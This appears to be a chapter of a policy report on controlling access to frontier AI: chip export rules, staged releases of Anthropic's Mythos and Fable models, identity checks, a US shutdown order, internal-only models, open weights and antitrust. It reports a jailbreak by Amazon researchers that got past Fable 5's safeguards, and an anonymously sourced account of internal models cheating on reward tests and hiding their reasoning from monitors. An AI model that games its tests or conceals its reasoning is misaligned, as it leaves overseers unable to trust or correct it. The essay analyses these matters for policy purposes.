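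A better argument against tight controls is that China's small share of compute has not kept its developers from building competitive models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about two-thirds of the traffic that Akimitsu measured on OpenRouter, though low prices may explain part of that. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but their access to rented chips makes the effect hard to measure. The November rule will help show how much those rentals mattered.

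On the evidence so far, withholding the best chips from China looks like a better policy than selling them to keep China dependent, because Beijing won't accept the dependence. But sales to the Gulf can create the dependence that Hirschman described, since neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has an advanced chip industry to protect and both want American technology. Microsoft and Nvidia warned that stricter rules would drive such countries to Chinese suppliers. That could happen eventually, but Huawei would first have to make enough chips to serve China.

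### Who keeps control if Nvidia loses share

If Nvidia's customers move to AMD, Google or Amazon, the US government loses little authority, because all four companies are American. Together they supplied about 97 per cent of the computing power that the major chipmakers shipped in the second quarter of 2026. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index was about 9,300 when calculated by the designer's country, roughly double the figure by company.

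Washington would have more companies to supervise, though. More chips would also stay in their makers' own data centres, where customers rent them, so controls on remote access would matter more and controls on shipments less. But Washington would lose control if customers switched to Huawei.

Other governments have more direct authority over the layers behind the chips:

| Layer | Main suppliers | Government with the most direct authority |
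|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Gallium | Chinese refiners | China |

The United States tries to extend its controls to these layers. The November rule tightened checks on chip factories and packaging companies, which now need to establish where a chip's designer is based and who owns that company. A chip designer with a Chinese parent generally needs US approval before TSMC can make advanced data-centre chips for it.

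The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further by restricting sales of older deep-ultraviolet scanners and advanced etching tools to China. It would cover whole companies, so that Chinese chipmakers couldn't buy equipment for an older factory and move it to an advanced one. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, after which the United States could impose its own under the foreign direct product rule (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)). The deadline reflects the limits of American control, since Washington must persuade or pressure allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. Companies that lose Chinese sales also have reason to design American parts out of their machines.

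ASML's scanners are probably the most durable source of control, because China would need many years to build an equivalent. However, Huawei claims to make nearly state-of-the-art chips without them. If it can do so cheaply and in large numbers, the Netherlands and the United States would lose much of their control over China's chip supply.

China also has leverage. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Days earlier, its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. A long ban would hurt American manufacturers at first, but would also raise prices enough to make gallium production elsewhere worthwhile.

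## Deciding who may use a frontier model

Export licences affect who can fill a data centre with advanced chips, but a company without chips can still use a frontier model through its developer's API. A developer that keeps the model's weights to itself can refuse that company access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their models' strongest hacking capabilities from ordinary customers, and the US government began to influence who could use them.

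### Terms, identity checks and regional bans

Contractual usage terms are a developer's weakest control. They list what customers may not do and give the developer grounds to close an account. They restrain companies that fear a lawsuit or bad publicity, but they don't stop a criminal who lies, and the developer has to notice a breach before it can act. They also depend on the developer's bargaining power. The Pentagon found other suppliers when Anthropic insisted on its limits.

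Developers therefore back up their terms with software. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this "safety margin" much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose people send a model a million programming requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests blocks 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99 and 3 per cent, the classifier blocks four more attacks and about 20,000 more harmless requests.

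Some users will still find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

Identity checks are stronger because they tie an account to a person. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), users can prove who they are with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes. In April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who went through further checks could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It can look for flaws in a compiled program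 without its source code.

An identity check makes it harder for someone to return after a ban, but it can't show what they intend or who is using a stolen account. OpenAI also has less information about customers who reach its models through other companies' platforms. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit its most permissive models on those platforms. Cloud platforms are now a main sales channel, so the developer often has the least information about customers where its sales are growing.

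To enforce a ban on customers in a particular country, a developer can check their internet addresses and payment cards, but customers can hide their location or buy through a foreign subsidiary. They can also get access through a partner, as ByteDance reportedly did when it used OpenAI's models under a Microsoft cloud licence. Nationality is harder to check than location. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers to consider whether they need to control access by nationality.

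Banning customers also does little to control how a model's answers are used once they leave the developer's servers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it has accused Chinese developers of training cheaper models on Claude's outputs in "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). They also say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

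### How access to Mythos widened

In a staged release, the developer picks the first users. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted organisations that maintain important software to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

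Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million in free use, or roughly $2 million each on average.

| Date (2026) | Who could use Mythos or Fable |
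|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly American (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Existing partners (Mythos 5); the public (Fable 5) |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, after a US order |
| 26 June | Some US organisations again (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |
| 21 August | Business customers of Anthropic's code scanner, who see Mythos 5's results but can't prompt it |
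| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three tiers (Mythos 5.1) |
| 30 November | Verified security teams in the US public sector (Mythos 5.2) |

Anthropic chose the members of the second group mainly by how much damage a successful attack on their software would do. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included the payments network SWIFT, Samsung and NATO, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. Banks, regulators and governments outside the United States had complained about being left out of the first group.

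Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes requests about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This lets Anthropic decide access request by request, so it was able to sell the model's programming and research skills to everyone nine weeks after calling Mythos Preview too risky for general release.

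The August change works similarly. A customer of Anthropic's scanner receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct use is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model. The drawback is that customers get only the tasks the product's designers thought of.

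#### How long Anthropic was alone

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tested both on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos finished it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs each are too few to rank the two models, but no earlier model had finished the test.

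The short lead matters because fixing software is slow. By late May the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck. If the partners could fix 2,000 a month, they would need five months to fix 10,000 flaws and would fix about 1,000 in two weeks.

However, OpenAI limited who could use GPT-5.5's full hacking skills. The public version had strict safeguards, and on 7 May the company began a limited preview of a more permissive version, which it described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Defenders therefore kept part of their head start over criminals, but Anthropic no longer decided alone who could use a model this strong.

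OpenAI used the same two-part release in September. It planned to sell its Astra model broadly but at first offer the model's strongest hacking skills only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### When the US government shut the models off

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

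Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had presented only verbal evidence.

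Anthropic then tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result. But if the result is correct, the order removed two models from the market for a capability that customers could already get from others.

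The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged legitimate programming requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary also required Anthropic to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

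Being an early user helped during the shutdown. The security companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access less than three weeks after its invitation became public (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

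Washington also influenced access less formally. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic in the spring not to widen access to Mythos. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI delayed the public launch. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that developers might try to game any benchmarks the rules relied on.

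### Models that never leave the developer

The strongest control is to keep a model for internal use only. Outsiders then can't jailbreak it, distil it or use it to attack anyone. The developer still has to worry about theft of the weights, misuse by its own staff, and the model doing something harmful during testing.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" it had no plans to sell. The model was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Staff used both models "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

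By November the gap had apparently grown. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more capable than the ones they sold, and that researchers could not reliably control them. The sources gave two main reasons for this lack of control, summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Models trained with rewards for passing tests can learn to cheat on them, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

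Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were fixable. They also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, in which the companies would offer the models only through narrower business, scientific and mathematical products. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back releases even when that is costly. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

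The report also gives examples of what the internal models can do. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and one of OpenAI's internal models helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Two dozen anonymous sources show that the worry inside the companies is real, but not how many of the thousands of employees share it.

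An internal model can still strengthen its owner's market position. Suppose a developer's best public model makes its researchers 20 per cent more productive and its best internal model makes them 50 per cent more productive. A competitor can buy access only to the public model. The developer gives up sales by keeping the better model internal, but its research runs 25 per cent faster (1.5 / 1.2) than that of a competitor with equally good staff and the same chips. Korinek and Vipra described this feedback, which grows with the gap between internal and public models.

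Keeping a model internal also makes oversight harder. The June executive order ties the government's early look to a planned release, so the government may never get that look at an internal model. Customers and independent testers can't measure the model either.

### How early access becomes an advantage

Selective access makes AI developers the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). An organisation with early access can fix its software first and learn how to organise the work. Anthropic's first partners had about eight weeks before the second group joined, and some had started several weeks before the April announcement. They used the time to write patches and check new code before releasing it.

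Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks can gain more than this because they sell protection to others. From August, a hospital that doesn't qualify for Mythos could look forward to buying a security product that runs Mythos in the background, but only from a company that Anthropic had let in. A competing security company without access would have to use a weaker model or lose the sale. Once the hospital's staff had learned one product, the hospital would have less reason to switch, even after the competitor got access. Arthur's model of adoption has the same pattern, except that here Anthropic, as the model's supplier, picks the early winners.

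Organisations lobbied Anthropic for access for two months. When Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing's list with three tiers in October, it moved existing members straight into the Specialized Access tier. Anthropic's own scanner got Mythos 5 on 21 August, while partners' products were still "coming soon". Integrating the model into another company's product takes time, so the delay alone doesn't prove favouritism.

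The larger harm, that users with access would build products nobody else could match, is still only a fear. Axios listed it in June as something to watch. Later events made it less likely, because access widened repeatedly, excluded companies could apply to OpenAI, and the price fell. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives prices starting at $8 and $40, a cut of 68 per cent.

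#### Open early, closed late

Antitrust officials worry that a developer may offer generous access and then tighten it once customers can't easily leave. Besanson, whose model covers such a change, calls it "open early / closed late", a name taken from a speech by FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak.

Besanson expects this to pay only where three conditions hold:

1. Customers would have to rebuild and retest their products, or accept worse ones, if they switched models.
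2. The developer, or a small group of developers, sells products that compete with its customers' products.
3. The developer can worsen customers' service without changing the price.

Cybersecurity meets the second and third conditions, since Anthropic sells a scanner alongside its partners' products and decides which model each customer can reach. It may not meet the first while OpenAI offers a comparable model. Access to Mythos has also widened, from about 50 users to several hundred organisations and then to open applications.

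Meta's decision to keep the weights of Muse Spark after giving away those of Llama may be a better example of a company restricting access after others have built on its models. If Anthropic and OpenAI began to keep every new frontier model internal, customers who had built on their public models would see the same pattern, even if safety was the only motive.

The main difficulty with Besanson's remedy is telling the two motives apart. The remedy would require a dominant provider to give similarly placed buyers the same terms and quality, with auditors flagging persistent gaps of more than 15 per cent in slow responses or refused requests. But a developer that vets its customers for safety can argue that no two are similarly placed. Outsiders could test that argument if the developer published its criteria. OpenAI says it wants "clear, objective criteria" and automated checks, because it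 doesn't think it is appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic has published general requirements, but in June it declined to name its new partners (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants*, 2026), so outsiders couldn't check who had got in and why.

### Open weights put a time limit on refusal

None of these controls work on a model whose weights anyone can download. Dario Amodei argues that a developer that releases weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters see this loss of control as the main benefit, because no company can decide who uses the model. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights strengthen competition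 and help customers avoid lock-in.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best American models on sale, so a developer's refusal is effective for only about that long. If the gap is six months, a company that Anthropic turned away in April could download a comparable model in October and use it without a classifier monitoring its use. The company would still need accelerators to run the model, but it could rent them.

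The length of the gap depends on the task. It was zero for the flaws in Amazon's report, which Kimi K2.7 could also find, but it is longer for Mythos's best work. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Anthropic had earlier greatly overestimated how long the first rival would take, so June 2027 deserves less trust than December 2026.

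Chinese developers can distil a model that Anthropic sells but not one it keeps internal, so holding back its best models may lengthen their lead over open-weight models. Cheaper compute or better training methods would shorten that lead.

Once a strong open-weight model is released, it spreads quickly. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by August 2026. A government could ask Hugging Face to take a model down, but it couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

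A staged release is therefore best judged by what defenders do during the delay. Refusing wider access only postpones attacks unless hospitals and power companies patch their systems before an equally strong open-weight model appears.

### Is it safer to have few developers?

People who want only a few frontier developers argue mainly that a small number is easier to oversee. A government can test three companies' models before release, and one letter was enough to shut off Fable 5 worldwide on the evening of 12 June. Each additional developer might also release a dangerous model by mistake or out of ambition. In June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which few people would want more companies to hold.

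Joint restraint is also easier in a small group. Suppose developers that hold back a dangerous model together gain a total of 10 a year, for example by avoiding a costly race, and share it equally. A developer that breaks away takes the whole 10 for one year, after which everyone races and the gain disappears. With two developers, each gets 5 a year, so a developer gains more by breaking away only if restraint would otherwise have lasted less than two years. That threshold rises to five years with five developers and ten years with ten. Few companies would count on ten years of cooperation in a field where the leader changes within months.

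The example assumes that everyone notices when a developer breaks away. A developer that trains a stronger model and keeps it internal could keep racing without others noticing. Having few developers also hasn't been enough to make them cooperate. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking skills. The same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

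Opponents argue that this much discretion gives a few developers power that nobody elected them to have. Anthropic decided which banks and power companies could use Mythos to defend themselves, around the time it filed to go public. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the threat to get attention, though companies that tested Mythos later confirmed its abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that extra scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

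Having few developers also means that one failure affects many people. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a single narrow jailbreak and a government order that included no details. Those who could switch to GPT-5.5 could keep working, but they could not have done so if Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, as it was on the Pentagon's classified networks.

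The oversight argument is right that fewer developers are easier to control, but the June order shows that the quality of that control matters as much. The government stopped Anthropic in hours without publishing its evidence or giving the company a way to contest it beforehand. More competition would not have fixed that. Amodei's own proposal, a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process, would work with three developers or ten, though ten would require more staff. It would not reach Chinese open-weight developers, so its effect on the most dangerous uses would still fade as those developers caught up.

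Forcing developers to share more is a less promising way to reduce their power. In Xu and colleagues' model, a law requiring full openness makes it easy for customers to leave. A developer that would have charged a low early price to keep them then charges a high one instead, which can do more harm than the openness does good. This result disappears in some cases where customers can carry their experience to another model, and business customers who already use several models are probably close to that situation.

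### Competitors who agree to slow down

Under American antitrust law, competitors take a legal risk if they agree to hold back products, even for safety reasons. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements among competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products fairly clearly does that. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that the ban protected public safety.

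On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. If such an agreement slowed development, someone who pays $20 a month would get a worse model than competition would have produced by then.

The harder part is proving an agreement. Companies don't break the law by independently reaching the same decision or saying similar things in public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's different decisions in August are evidence against a joint plan. But a court could infer an agreement from private contacts, so the companies' lawyers have reason to discourage the conversations that joint restraint needs.

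Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk to each other about safety. Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what competitors may discuss.

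Guidance would be enough to allow much useful cooperation. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. The shared scale restricts competition very little because each company would still decide for itself what to release.

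An agreement between developers to stop training or to withhold a class of models limits what customers can buy, so antitrust guidance alone would probably not protect it. An exemption could, but competitors allowed to meet about when to release models could also use those meetings to discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers. If Congress or a regulator required every developer to hold back models that fail a published test, the companies would not need to agree among themselves, and a newcomer could pass the same test.
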